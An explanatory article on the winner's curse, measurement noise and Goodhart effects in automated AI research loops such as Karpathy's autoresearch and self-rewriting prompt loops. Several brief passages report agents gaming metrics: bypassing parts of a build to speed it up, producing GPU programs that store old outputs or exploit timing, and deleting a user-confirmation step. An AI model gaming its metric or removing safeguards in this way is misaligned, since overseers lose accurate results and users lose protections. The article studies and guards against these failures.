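# Selection on Metrics in Automated AI Research: the Winner's Curse, Goodhart Effects and Statistical Safeguards

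## How an automated research loop works and what can go wrong

An automated research loop is a program that repeatedly proposes a change to a system, runs an experiment, scores the result and decides whether to keep the change. The system may be a machine-learning model, ordinary software or a prompt. Engineers have run such loops for years under the name AutoML, in which an algorithm varies a model's settings or architecture, often at random, and keeps whatever scores best. In newer loops, an agent proposes the changes. An agent is a language model that can edit files, run commands and read the output. It can rewrite arbitrary code and choose its next experiment based on all the earlier ones.

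Every loop of this kind selects systems by their scores, and this selection changes how the winning score should be interpreted. The best of a hundred scores usually overstates how well its system performs. The size of the overstatement, and whether a program can correct for it without human oversight, depend on where the error in the score comes from.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

The best-known small example of an automated research loop is *autoresearch*, which Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, published in March 2026. It has three main files. `prepare.py` prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent may not edit it. `train.py` contains a small language model, the optimizer that adjusts its weights and the training procedure, and the agent may change any of it. `program.md` contains instructions in ordinary prose, which a human writes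 and revises.

The agent first runs the untouched code to get a baseline. It then edits `train.py`, saves the edit in Git (software that can restore any earlier version), trains the model for exactly five minutes on a single GPU and reads one number. The edited version is called the *candidate*, and the best version so far is the *incumbent*. If the candidate's number is better, the candidate becomes the new incumbent. If the number is worse, or the run crashes, the agent restores the incumbent and tries something else. This allows about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred in a night.

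The loop's *acceptance rule* is the condition for replacing the incumbent. According to the tutorial *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, the required margin here is effectively zero, so the loop uses *greedy acceptance*, meaning that any improvement counts, however small. Karpathy softens this rule slightly by instructing the agent to pass up a tiny gain that would make the code ugly.

The fixed five minutes make experiments comparable whatever the agent changes, such as the size of the model or the number of examples in each training step. But a faster GPU fits more training into the same time, so the best model on one computer may not be the best on another. Karpathy warns that results from different platforms are not comparable.

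The score is validation bits per byte, or val_bpb, and lower is better. A language model reads text in tokens, chunks that are often a word or part of one, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Average loss per token is awkward for comparing models, because a scheme that chops text more finely makes each guess easier without making the model any better. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the standard correction, which spreads the loss over the bytes of the text and converts it to bits:

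bits per byte = (number of tokens ÷ number of bytes) × (average loss per token ÷ ln 2)

If tokens average 4.5 bytes and the average loss is 3.1, the model scores about 0.99. Autoresearch computes this score on a fixed block of about 21 million tokens that the model never trains on.

Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, reports the run that made the project famous. Over two days, an agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, and its training time fell by 11%. That figure comes from the leaderboard of *nanochat*, the fuller training codebase that Karpathy simplified to make autoresearch. The leaderboard records how long a machine with eight H100 GPUs needs to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on CORE, a composite of 22 language tasks. The record on March 4, 2026 was 2.02 hours. The agent's changes reduced it to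 1.80 hours, and a second round of automated search reduced it to 1.65.

That run probably did not use the published setup, because at twelve experiments an hour one GPU would complete 576 in two days, and *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* traces the leaderboard changes to a private run on a 12-layer model. The tutorial also describes a smaller session on one H100, in which the agent ran 126 experiments in about ten and a half hours. It kept 23, discarded 102 and lost one to a crash, and val_bpb fell from 0.9979 to 0.9697.

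The 11% time saving is stronger evidence than the fall in val_bpb because Karpathy measured it after the search, on a larger model and with a different measure of quality. But it is evidence about all twenty changes together. If twelve of them helped and eight did nothing or were slightly harmful, together they could still have saved the same amount of time.

### Training data, selection data and audit data

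The *selection set* is data held out of training that the loop uses to score candidates and choose among them. Most papers call it the validation or development set. An *audit set* comes from the same source, but nobody has used it for training, search or selection, so it can still give an unbiased measurement of the final result. In autoresearch, the 21 million tokens are the selection set, and the basic loop has no audit set.

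Researchers often call both kinds of data "held-out", which means only that the model did not train on them. That description was good enough when someone trained one model and measured it once. An automated loop, however, uses each held-out score to decide which code to keep. Those decisions carry information about the held-out text into the code, even though the model never trains on that text.

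Even careful work can blur the line between development and test data. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu et al., 2026) criticizes earlier evaluations for not separating the two clearly. Its system, Arbor, lets the agent consult a development score freely but bars it from using the test score to explore. Yet Arbor promotes a candidate to "current best" only if it improves on a held-out evaluation, and the formal goal of the task is to return the candidate with the highest test score. The test data are therefore used in selection, though they reveal much less than the development data because they are used only when a candidate is considered for promotion. An unbiased estimate of the final system's performance would need another dataset that had not been used in any promotion decision.

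### What a score is made of

A candidate's *true effect* is the change in performance it would show on unlimited fresh data, averaged over random seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the model's starting weights. Nobody can observe a true effect directly, but changing the seed must have a true effect of zero because the definition averages over seeds. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* notes that a change of seed helped in one session and failed to help in another. When a new seed happens to improve the measured result, a greedy loop cannot distinguish it from a real improvement.

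Two further quantities describe how far a score is off. *Inflation* belongs to a single system: its score on the selection set minus its true performance. *Overstatement* belongs to a comparison: the gain measured on the selection set minus the true gain. Suppose the incumbent scores 71.0% on some test and its true performance is 70.0%, while a candidate scores 72.5% and its true performance is 70.5%. Their inflations are 1.0 and 2.0 points. The measured gain is 1.5 points, the true gain is 0.5, and the overstatement is 1.0, the difference between the two inflations. If both systems were inflated equally, the comparison between them would be sound even though both scores were wrong. (For a loss such as val_bpb, where lower is better, the signs flip.)

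So far "performance" has meant performance on the metric. The researcher usually wants something else, for which the metric stands in. With the goal expressed in the metric's units, a candidate's measured gain has three parts:

measured gain = true effect on the goal + gap + noise

The gap is the candidate's true effect on the metric minus its true effect on the goal. The noise is the remainder, which comes from the finite selection set and random variation between training runs. Three different problems follow.

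A loop can mistake noise for improvement. If a hundred candidates have no real effect, their scores will still differ. Some will beat the incumbent, and the best may look quite good. Noise that averages zero over all the candidates averages above zero over the ones the loop keeps for their high scores. This effect is called the winner's curse, and its size depends on how many candidates compete and how noisy the scores are. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) measured the noise in a version of autoresearch for Apple computers. On a Mac mini, repeated five-minute runs of the same recipe had a standard deviation of 0.038 bits per byte. Halving the model's depth setting gained about nine times that much, which is too large to attribute to noise. The entire 126-experiment session on the H100 gained only 0.028, but that gain can't be compared directly with the Mac's noise, because the Mac completes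 only 20 training steps in five minutes with the unchanged recipe. On the Mac itself, one run per candidate would give almost no information about gains of a few thousandths.

Reusing the same selection data causes a separate problem. A new seed changes the random variation in training, but the selection set keeps the same quirks. If it happens to contain unusually many sports reports, every change that helps with sports reports will score too well on every run. An agent that reads its own log will see these changes succeed and propose more like them, so the selection set's quirks will favor later candidates from the start. This is called *adaptive overfitting*. Scoring a candidate on fresh text will expose it, but rerunning the candidate on the same text will not.

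The third problem is optimizing a metric that is not the goal. In autoresearch the metric is the loss of a small model after five minutes of training, and the goal is presumably better training of larger models. The best batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update of its weights, can differ between the two. In a 40-experiment run that an engineer described for O'Reilly, halving the batch gave the biggest single improvement because it fitted more updates into the five minutes. On the nanochat leaderboard, where training takes hours, Karpathy cut the time from 2.91 to 2.76 hours in February by raising the batch to a million tokens. That entry had a slightly worse val_bpb than the one before it (0.74645 against 0.74504) but a better CORE score (0.2602 against 0.2578). Differences that small could be noise, as CORE varies a little between identical runs, but a loop using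 val_bpb alone would have selected the earlier model.

The metric can also diverge from the goal in cruder ways. When engineers at Shopify used a similar loop to reduce their software's build time, the agent sometimes made the build faster by deleting or bypassing things the build was supposed to include. When selecting on a metric breaks its link to the goal, the result is called a *Goodhart effect*.

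More data helps with the first two problems. If v is the variance, from one test item to the next, of the difference between candidate and incumbent, then n independent items leave noise with a standard deviation of √(v/n), so a hundred times as many items cut it tenfold. Extra training runs shrink the noise from seeds in the same way. A larger selection set also has smaller chance patterns for an agent to fit, and a fresh set has different ones. The gap depends on neither n nor the number of runs, so a bigger test measures the wrong quantity more precisely. An audit set will expose a gain that came from luck or overfitting, but a candidate whose whole gain lies in the gap will still pass.

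### What the human researcher does

A person testing ideas by hand does more than apply the bare rule. In nanochat, Karpathy retrains a 12-layer model and checks val_bpb plotted against steps, time and computation, as well as the CORE score, memory use and training speed. He also requires a change to work at every depth of model, a part of the goal that no single score measures. Researchers typically doubt a surprisingly large gain and run the experiment again. A 5% warmup (a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training) looked promising in one autoresearch session but did not reproduce in a later one.

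People also catch some problems that none of the three terms covers. In the O'Reilly account, the agent kept nine of its 40 changes and then stalled, finding nothing worth keeping from experiment 30 to 38. The engineer read the logs and found that a linter, a program that tidies code, had been resetting one learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 each time the agent saved the file. The scores were accurate, but they came from experiments the agent had not chosen to run. The agent compared versions in Git, where nothing looked wrong, and the problem wasted about four hours of computing.

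The same engineer had earlier set agents to improve 15 reusable prompts. The agents rewrote 13 and made three of those worse, which only a manual review revealed. One agent removed a step that asked the user for confirmation, because nobody had written down its purpose. Another made a description so precise that it no longer matched the vague, misspelled requests that real users type.

Guarding the evaluator is also partly a human job. AI Engineer's *Autoresearch and Automated Experimentation* points out that the ban on editing `prepare.py` is an instruction to the agent, which does not prove that any access control enforces it. It also cites a 2026 report by Recursive, whose automated search for faster GPU programs produced candidates that stored old outputs or exploited details of the timing. Recursive tightened its correctness checks, kept human inspection in its validation, and acknowledged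 that errors could still go undetected.

Karpathy expects the leading labs to run swarms of agents on small models and promote the best ideas to larger ones, while "humans (optionally) contribute on the edges", as Kahn quotes him. If people do step back, something else has to check the results. A program can retrain a candidate with new seeds or score it on fresh text, and a statistical rule can set how large a gain must be before it counts. But if an agent makes a build faster by bypassing part of it, rerunning the build would only confirm that it is faster, and noticing the problem requires knowing what the build is for.

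## Why the best-scoring candidate is overestimated

The winner's curse arises even when a test is unbiased for every candidate. A high score can come from a large true effect, a lucky error or some of each, and picking the top score favors both.

People who study business decisions described this problem long before anyone automated research. Harrison and March (1984) used the term *postdecision surprise* for an option's actual value minus the value its chooser expected. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that this surprise is negative on average even when every estimate is unbiased, and called the effect the "optimizer's curse". The name "winner's curse" comes from auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an oil field's value tends to buy it.

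The proof does not depend on how the errors are distributed. Here, the winner is the option with the highest estimate, and the best option is the one with the highest true value.

- The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate, or it would not have won.
- The best option's estimate equals its true value on average, because the estimates played no part in making it the best.
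- The best option's true value is at least as high as the winner's.

On average, the winner's estimated value is at least as high as its true value. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) prove in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* that the estimate is strictly higher on average whenever there is some chance of picking the wrong option.

Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect with three options, all truly worth zero, and estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chooser overestimates the selected option by 0.85 on average. The overestimate shrinks as the true values move apart. When they are one standard deviation apart, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time and still overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 on average, according to Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007). The original paper gave 0.22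 because its simulation contained an error.

The effect can also be large outside simulations. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö studied 5,610 choices among transportation projects from 2000 to 2014, in which costs exceeded the estimates by $2.77 billion in total. They attribute only about 24% of the overrun to estimates that were too low across the board, and the rest to selection. This split depends on their statistical model, because nobody knows what the rejected projects would have cost.

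### How much of the winner's lead is real

To calculate the size of the overestimate, suppose that a research loop tests K candidates. Their true effects and measurement errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations s and e respectively. A measured effect is the true effect plus the error, and the variances of independent quantities add, so the measured effects have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²).

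Now write κ_K (kappa) for the expected maximum of K draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It has no simple exact formula, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates it: 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. On average, the winner's measured lead over the average candidate is

measured lead = κ_K · √(s² + e²)

and the part of it that is real is

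true lead = measured lead × s² / (s² + e²)

The difference between the two, κ_K · e² / √(s² + e²), is the winner's curse.

The fraction s² / (s² + e²) describes *regression to the mean*, in which candidates that score far from the average usually have true effects closer to it. Suppose a candidate scores 8 points above average when s is 1 point and e is 3.2. A true effect of 8 points would be eight standard deviations from the mean, which practically never happens, while an error of 8 points would be only two and a half standard deviations. Most of the 8 points must therefore be error. For normal distributions, the expected true effect and expected error are proportional to their variances, here about 1 to 10, so the candidate's expected true lead is one eleventh of 8 points, or about 0.7.

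This holds for the winner as for any other candidate with the same score. The loop chooses the winner by score alone, so once the scores are known, knowing that a candidate won adds no information about its error. Breeders have used the same equation since at least the 1930s. If a farmer breeds from the tallest plants, the offspring exceed the average height by only the heritable part of their parents' height advantage.

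### A worked example

Suppose a loop tests a hundred changes to a question-answering system. Their true effects average zero with a spread of 1 percentage point, and the per-item variance v of the difference between candidate and incumbent is 0.1. With right-or-wrong scoring, v is close to the share of questions that only one of the two systems answers correctly, so they differ on about ten items in a 100-item selection set. If each of those items is equally likely to favor either system, the score difference has a standard deviation of √10 ≈ 3.2 items, or 3.2 percentage points.

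The measured effects then have a standard deviation of √(1 + 10) = 3.3 points, and the best of a hundred candidates appears 2.51 × 3.3 = 8.3 points better than the incumbent. One eleventh of that is real, so the true gain is 0.8 points. With 1,600 items, e falls to 0.8 points and the real share rises to 62%. The winner then appears only 3.2 points better than the incumbent, but its true gain is 2.0 points, more than twice the gain with the smaller test.

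An error-free test would find the candidate with the largest true effect, which averages 2.5 points in a group of a hundred. With a 100-item test, the loop gets less than a third of that gain but records more than three times that gain in its log.

More candidates increase both figures, as the following calculations show (in percentage points).

| Candidates | Apparent gain, 100 items | True gain, 100 items | Apparent gain, 1,600 items | True gain, 1,600 items |
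|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 10.8 | 1.0 | 4.1 | 2.5 |

Because κ_K does not appear in the fraction, the share of the lead that is real stays the same however many candidates are compared. In this model, searching more candidates never makes the expected result worse, but improves it only slowly, because κ_K can't exceed √(2 ln K). On 100 items, going from ten candidates to a thousand adds half a point of true gain and more than five points of overstatement.

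The computing budget also has to be divided between candidates and items. Testing 100 candidates on 1,600 items each takes 160,000 evaluations and yields 2.0 points. The same budget yields about 1.0 point with 1,600 candidates and 100 items each, and 1.5 points with ten candidates and 16,000 items each. The best division depends on s and v, which the designer of a loop rarely knows in advance.

### When the top scorer is the wrong choice

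If all candidates come from the same distribution and have equally noisy scores, the top scorer is still the best available choice. The correction only lowers the estimate of its effect.

When some candidates' scores are noisier than others, the candidate with the highest score may not be the best choice. Consider two candidates scored on 100 items. One rewrites a prompt and differs from the incumbent on 40% of items, so its e is 6.3 points, and it measures 4 points better. The other fixes a small detail and differs on 2.5% of items, so its e is 1.6 points, and it measures 2 points better. If s is 1 point for both kinds of change, their expected true effects are 0.1 and 0.6 points, and the small fix is the better choice. Sweeping changes probably have a wider spread of true effects, which would reduce this difference or reverse it. But a loop that ranks candidates by raw score doesn't adjust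 for noise, so it favors changes that alter many answers.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution of true values that seems plausible before the test, combines it with the estimates and ranks the options by the result. With normal distributions, this means pulling each score toward the average in the proportion given above. Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use. An executive who faces one unusual investment has little evidence for choosing one, but a research loop tests many similar candidates. It can estimate s² by subtracting the variance due to noise from the variance of their measured effects.

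Estimating s² from the measured effects works well only if the noise is modest. In the example with 1,600 items, the measured effects have a variance of 1.6, and a hundred candidates give an estimate of s² with a standard error of about 0.2, where the true value is 1. With 100 items, the variance is 11, of which 10 is noise, and the standard error rises to about 1.6, so the estimate could easily be zero or three. The correction is therefore hardest to estimate when the selection set is small, which is also when it matters most.

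### When most changes are harmful

The example assumed that changes help as often as they hurt. Most changes to an already tuned system probably make it worse. Suppose the average true effect is −2 points and everything else is as before. On 100 items, the top-scoring of a hundred candidates now appears 6.3 points better than the incumbent but is actually 1.2 points worse. On 1,600 items, it appears 1.2 points better but is actually about equal.

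In those figures the overstatement is the same as before, because a lower average shifts the measured and true effects equally. A lower average does increase the overstatement when the loop also applies an acceptance rule. A loop like autoresearch tests one change at a time, so candidates don't compete with each other, and their errors average zero until the loop discards those that look bad. With an average effect of zero and 100 items, the loop keeps half of its candidates, which on average measure 2.6 points better but are really 0.2 points better. With an average effect of −2, it keeps 27% of them, which measure 2.0 points better but are really 1.6 points worse. The overstatement rises from 2.4 to 3.7 points.

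A harmful change can pass only if a favorable error is large enough to hide the harm. Hu and Tang (2026) give a simple case in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. A candidate whose true effect is −e passes 16% of the time, and when it does, its error averages 1.53e. The log then records, on average, a gain of about 0.5e for a change that lowers performance by e.

A loop that tested only such candidates would get steadily worse, even though it recorded every change it accepted as an improvement. If it tested four per round, with independent errors and fresh test items, it would accept a candidate in about half of its rounds. The decline would be faster with more candidates per round and slower with more test items.

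### Measurements on self-rewriting language models

Whether real loops behave this way depends on the distribution of true effects, which normally can't be observed. Hu and Tang, of Meta and Microsoft, measured it for a small, cheap kind of loop in which a language model rewrites its own instructions. They used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, mostly with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 kinds of request (Banking77) and solving grade-school math problems (GSM8K).

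Each run starts from a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In every generation, the model receives the current instruction, a description of the task and four examples it got wrong, and writes four new versions. The loop scores all four on the selection set and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction.

In the instrumented runs, Hu and Tang also scored every candidate, including the rejected ones, on 600 audit items. They could then estimate each candidate's true effect with a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points. Each combination of model and task had 55 to 152 candidates.

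The first rewrite often helped, since the original instruction was a single short sentence with room for improvement. On TREC, 75 to 100% of first-generation candidates beat the original. After that, only 4 to 39% of candidates improved on their incumbent, and the average effect ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 points. When a 14-billion-parameter model wrote the instructions for the smallest model, the results were little better, with 9 to 20% of its later proposals helping.

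The upper end of the 4 to 39% range is less certain than the lower end. On Banking77, 38% of the 7-billion-parameter model's later rewrites scored above their incumbent. But the estimated spread of true effects was only 0.6 points, well below the audit's standard error, so many of those apparent improvements could be noise in the audit.

Hu and Tang's model refines the formula above. A loop compares all candidates in a generation with the same incumbent on the same items. If the incumbent happens to do badly on those items, every candidate looks better by the same amount. This shared error changes the winner's apparent gain over the incumbent but not which candidate wins, so the formula for the winner's lead over the other candidates should leave it out. In the instrumented runs, it made up 40 to 56% of the error variance.

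In the worked example with 100 items, if half of the variance were shared, the winner's measured lead would fall from 8.3 to 6.1 points and its true lead would rise from 0.8 to 1.0. The simple formula therefore overstates the winner's curse when candidates are variations on one incumbent. The shared error averages zero on fresh items, but it may not on items the loop has used before, because the incumbent was selected on those same items.

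To test the model, Hu and Tang randomly split the 600 audit items into a mock selection set and a remainder, which they treated as the truth. They did this 200 times for each selection set size from 8 to 256 items. In each generation, they picked the candidate with the best score on the mock set and compared its lead over the generation's average on that set with its lead on the remainder.

With 16 items, the winner's real lead was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, depending on the model and task. A range this wide is plausible because the spread of true effects varied from 0.6 to 8.2 points. The formula puts the real lead at about 1% of the measured lead when the spread is 0.6 points, v is 0.1 and half of the error variance is shared.

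Across nine combinations of model, task and software, the formula's predicted share differed from the observed share by 0.064 on average. This is a good fit, but the test was easier than it may sound because Hu and Tang took the formula's inputs from the same runs they used to check it, and most combinations had only one or two runs.

The formula did worst where the true effects had heavy tails, meaning more extreme values than in a normal distribution. The extreme values here came from occasional catastrophic rewrites, which made the formula too optimistic. Suppose three of four candidates are equally good, the fourth is 30 points worse, and e is 5 points. The bad candidate raises s to 15, so the formula gives a real share of 90%. But the bad candidate almost never wins, and noise alone decides among the other three. The winner's measured lead over the average is 11.7 points, of which 7.5,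 or 64%, is real. When Hu and Tang replaced the normal distribution with the effects they had actually observed, the average difference fell to 0.034.

A loop can also estimate the real share from its own log, using only the generations completed so far. When tested, these predictions were off by about 0.10, averaged over a run. With 16 items, the winners' measured leads overstated the true ones by 5.0 points on average, and the correction brought the average to within 0.6 points of the true value. Estimates from a single run were much less reliable, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21 in the predicted share.

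In a different check, Hu and Tang examined 72 changes that ordinary loops with small selection sets accepted in their first generation, before any earlier decision had used the selection items. They took the distribution of true effects from separate pilot runs. With 16 items, the model predicted an overstatement of 6.0 points for the best of four candidates, rising to 9.0 points when the loop accepted that candidate. The observed average for accepted changes was 9.1 points. With 64 items, the predictions were 2.2 and 3.8 points, and the observed average was 3.2.

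The predictions matched less well on individual tasks. For the smallest model with 16 items, the predicted value on Banking77 was 7.0 points and the average was 12.9, while on TREC the predicted value was 5.9 and the average was 1.9. These averages come from four accepted changes on Banking77 and six on TREC, too few to tell whether the mismatch is due to chance or a fault in the model behind the predictions.

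## Where the noise in the scores comes from

The formulas for the winner's curse use a single number, e, for the standard deviation of the measurement error. This error has several random sources, and each must be reduced in a different way. If most of the noise comes from training runs, adding test items will raise the loop's operating costs but hardly improve its choices.

### Test items and sampled answers

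A selection set is one sample of the items it could have contained, and another sample would give a slightly different score. Scoring the candidate and the incumbent on the same items removes much of this noise from the difference between their scores, because an item that is hard for both lowers both scores. If each system answers about 80% of questions correctly, the difference has a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points when they are scored on separate sets of 100 items. On a shared set of 100 where they disagree about ten items, as in the earlier worked example, the standard deviation is 3.2 points.

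More items reduce the noise in either case. An effect seen on a very small set may not appear on a larger one. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-prompt test on which self-training seemed to lower a model's refusal rate for harmful requests by 10 points. A test with 50 prompts did not confirm the drop.

Language models add a second kind of noise because they normally choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this sampling noise from item noise and finds that sampling noise is typically larger in paired comparisons. Most of the item noise cancels because similar models tend to do badly on the same questions, but the sampling noise doesn't cancel because it is independent for each model.

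Asking each question several times and averaging reduces only the noise from sampled answers. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) scored fixed models with 32 answers per problem and repeated the whole evaluation with three sampling seeds. The standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.2 points on 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, and 0.2 to 0.8 points on 83 problems from the easier AMC. With one answer per problem, the AIME figures would be √32 ≈ 5.7 times as large, or about 4 to 7 points. These figures don't include the noise that comes from which 30 problems the competition set.

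### Training runs

If a candidate changes how a model trains, its score also depends on the training seed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson et al., 2018) showed that changing only the seed could make one algorithm look like two different ones. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier et al., 2021) found that data sampling, the model's starting weights and the choice of settings all markedly affected benchmark results.

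How much scores vary between random seeds depends on the training method. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, scores from three training runs of the main method had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. Xu and colleagues compared two kinds of self-training, in which a model trains on its own answers. Training only on answers that matched the known solution raised accuracy by 5.6 to 6.9 points, depending on the seed. Training on answers that agreed with the majority of the model's own attempts changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points with three seeds, an average of almost zero. An automated research loop that ran only the first of these seeds would have recorded a 4.0-point improvement.

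Only more training runs reduce this noise. Fixing the seed makes an experiment repeatable, but the result still depends on which seed was chosen. A candidate that changes the model's size will use the random numbers differently from the incumbent, so the same seed does not affect both scores equally.

A simple formula combines the three kinds of noise. Suppose a loop trains both systems r times and asks each trained model n questions, m times each. Then, approximately,

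e² = a/n + b/(n·m·r) + c/r

where a is the variance due to items, b the variance due to sampled answers and c the variance due to training. With one answer per question and no training noise, this reduces to the earlier v/n, with v = a + b.

The following table shows the noise when a = 0.03, b = 0.07 and training noise has a standard deviation of 1 point. The values of a and b add up to the 0.1 in the earlier worked example.

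| Questions (n) | Answers per question (m) | Training runs (r) | Noise e, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4 | 0.9 |

For the same number of answers, asking new questions reduces the noise more than repeating old ones. Repeats are useful when new questions are scarce, as on AIME. With a single training run, variation between training runs accounts for half of the error variance at 1,000 questions and about 90% at 10,000. Four training runs on 1,000 questions therefore give a more precise comparison than one run on 10,000.

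In autoresearch, b is zero because the loop computes the probability of a fixed text and samples no answers. With 21 million tokens, a/n is probably small too, which leaves the training run as the main source of noise. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a modified version of the loop. Their paper, *Large Discovery Models*, lists seven changes that the loop kept, with gains from 0.0048 to 0.0275 bits per byte. If repeated runs had a standard deviation of 0.005, the standard deviation of the difference between two single runs would be 0.007. The smallest gain would then be within the noise and the largest well outside it.

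### Data splits and batched requests

Scores also depend on how the labeled data is split into training and validation sets. A lucky split puts easy examples in the validation set, which raises the score. Averaging over several splits reduces this noise. The usual method is five-fold cross-validation, which trains the model five times and validates it on a different fifth of the data each time.

Using the same fixed split for every candidate also makes comparisons less noisy, because much of the luck of the split affects all candidates alike and cancels out. But the split's quirks stay the same for the whole search, so the loop can adaptively overfit to them.

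Some noise remains even when an engineer turns off random sampling and makes the model always output its most probable token. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer changes with it.

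Xu and colleagues tested this by giving an unchanged model the same 200 mathematics problems twice. With 64 requests running at once, 16 of the 200 answers changed between right and wrong. With one request at a time, four changed. If each change is equally likely to go either way, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of four problems, or 2 percentage points, when 16 answers change. Sending requests one at a time prevented most of these changes, but it is slow, and customers of a hosted model cannot control how the provider combines their requests with other people's. Averaging many sampled answers works better than trying to make a single answer repeatable.

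### An untrained model that appeared to learn

Xu and colleagues ran these tests as part of a study of self-training. Many such studies now count the individual problems a model starts or stops solving, because an average can hide losses. To find out how many of these changes appear by chance, Xu and colleagues evaluated an untrained copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B more than once, using the same procedure as for the trained models. Since this control model stayed the same between evaluations, any change in its results had to be an error.

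When judged on one answer per problem, with random sampling switched off, the untrained model appeared to lose the ability to solve 9 of 200 problems and gain the ability to solve 6. Its accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, but someone counting problems would conclude that training had destroyed more abilities than it created. When Xu and colleagues instead judged each problem by 128 sampled answers, the model lost the ability to solve one problem and gained none.

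The statistic for whether training "expanded" a model's abilities was less reliable. Researchers say that abilities have expanded if the trained model solves, at least once, a problem that the original model never solved. On 60 AIME problems, the original model failed 25 in all 128 attempts. In a second evaluation, without any training, it solved 7 of those 25, an expansion rate of 28%.

A model that fails a problem in one set of attempts may solve it in the next because of regression to the mean, here after bad luck instead of good. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, it has a 53% chance of failing 128 attempts in a row. Even after that, it has a 47% chance of solving the problem at least once in the next 128.

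Each of the seven apparent expansions was a single correct answer, so the obvious repair was to require two. That reduced the false rate to zero on this control, but one comparison was too little evidence to show that the rule works. Zero out of 25 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%, and the rule had been chosen to fit the same errors it was then tested on.

Xu and colleagues could check the rule without new evaluations, because each of their training experiments had begun by evaluating the untrained model. They had eleven such baselines, which give 110 comparisons when each serves in turn as "before" and "after". Across these, the two-success rule gave a false expansion rate of 5.8% on average and 13.6% at worst. One self-trained model had an expansion rate of 4.8%, which is no more than an untrained model shows but would look like a small real gain if the false rate were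 assumed to be zero. Four baselines would have been too few for a reliable estimate, since different sets of four gave average false rates from 2.2% to 9.8%. Nine were needed to bring the estimate reliably within 2 percentage points of the result from all eleven.

The better solution was to pool the baselines, which gave 1,408 answers per problem from the untrained model. For each problem, a statistical test then asks whether the trained model succeeds more often than this baseline would explain, with a correction for testing 60 problems at once. When Xu and colleagues treated each untrained evaluation in turn as if it came from a trained model, the test found no improvements in any of the eleven. (Eleven clean results still allow a false alarm in up to 24% of evaluations.)

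The test could still detect real changes. When the model trained on a stronger model's answers, it improved on 36, 37 and 33 of the 60 problems with three different training seeds. After self-training by majority vote, it improved on 19 problems with the first seed but on only four with each of the other two. Pooling the baselines had made the "before" measurement precise, but it could not reduce the random variation between training runs.

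A research loop can build a similar baseline by rescoring its incumbent from time to time. Autoresearch scores each incumbent once and compares later candidates with that score, so one lucky run makes real improvements harder to accept until a candidate beats it.

### Choosing the final entry in a competition

Research agents that build machine-learning models face most of these kinds of noise at once. The standard test for them is *MLE-bench* (2024), a set of 75 past Kaggle competitions. It compares an agent's final entry with the original human leaderboard and awards a bronze, silver or gold medal if the same score would have earned a human entrant one. The main score is the percentage of attempts that win any medal.

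Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, ran several agents on 22 of these competitions. Each agent spent 24 hours writing programs, scored them by cross-validation on the training data and submitted the one with the best validation score. If the agents had instead chosen their final entry by its score on the hidden test set, the medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher.

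Another experiment used the test score to guide the whole search. For the two agents that explored more widely, this gave no further benefit over choosing only the final entry that way, so their loss came almost entirely from the final choice. For the two greedy agents, which always worked on their current best program, choosing the final entry by test score recovered more than 60% of a gap of about 15 to 17 points.

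The 9 to 13 points are an upper limit on what a better selection method could gain. The same test set was used to choose the winner and to grade it, so part of the increase comes from the winner's curse. This effect can be large when results are counted in medals. If ten programs are all slightly too weak for a medal, and each has an independent 10% chance of getting one by luck, choosing the program with the highest test score wins a medal 65% of the time, even though all ten are equally good.

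Medal thresholds also make small differences look important. In one competition to identify cacti in aerial photographs, 150 teams had perfect scores of 1.0. *MLE-World* (2026) points out that an entry scoring 0.99996 there beats nearly 88% of the field but wins no medal. In the same study, nine of 17 tasks produced no medal in 306 submissions, so the medal rate could not show any progress on them.

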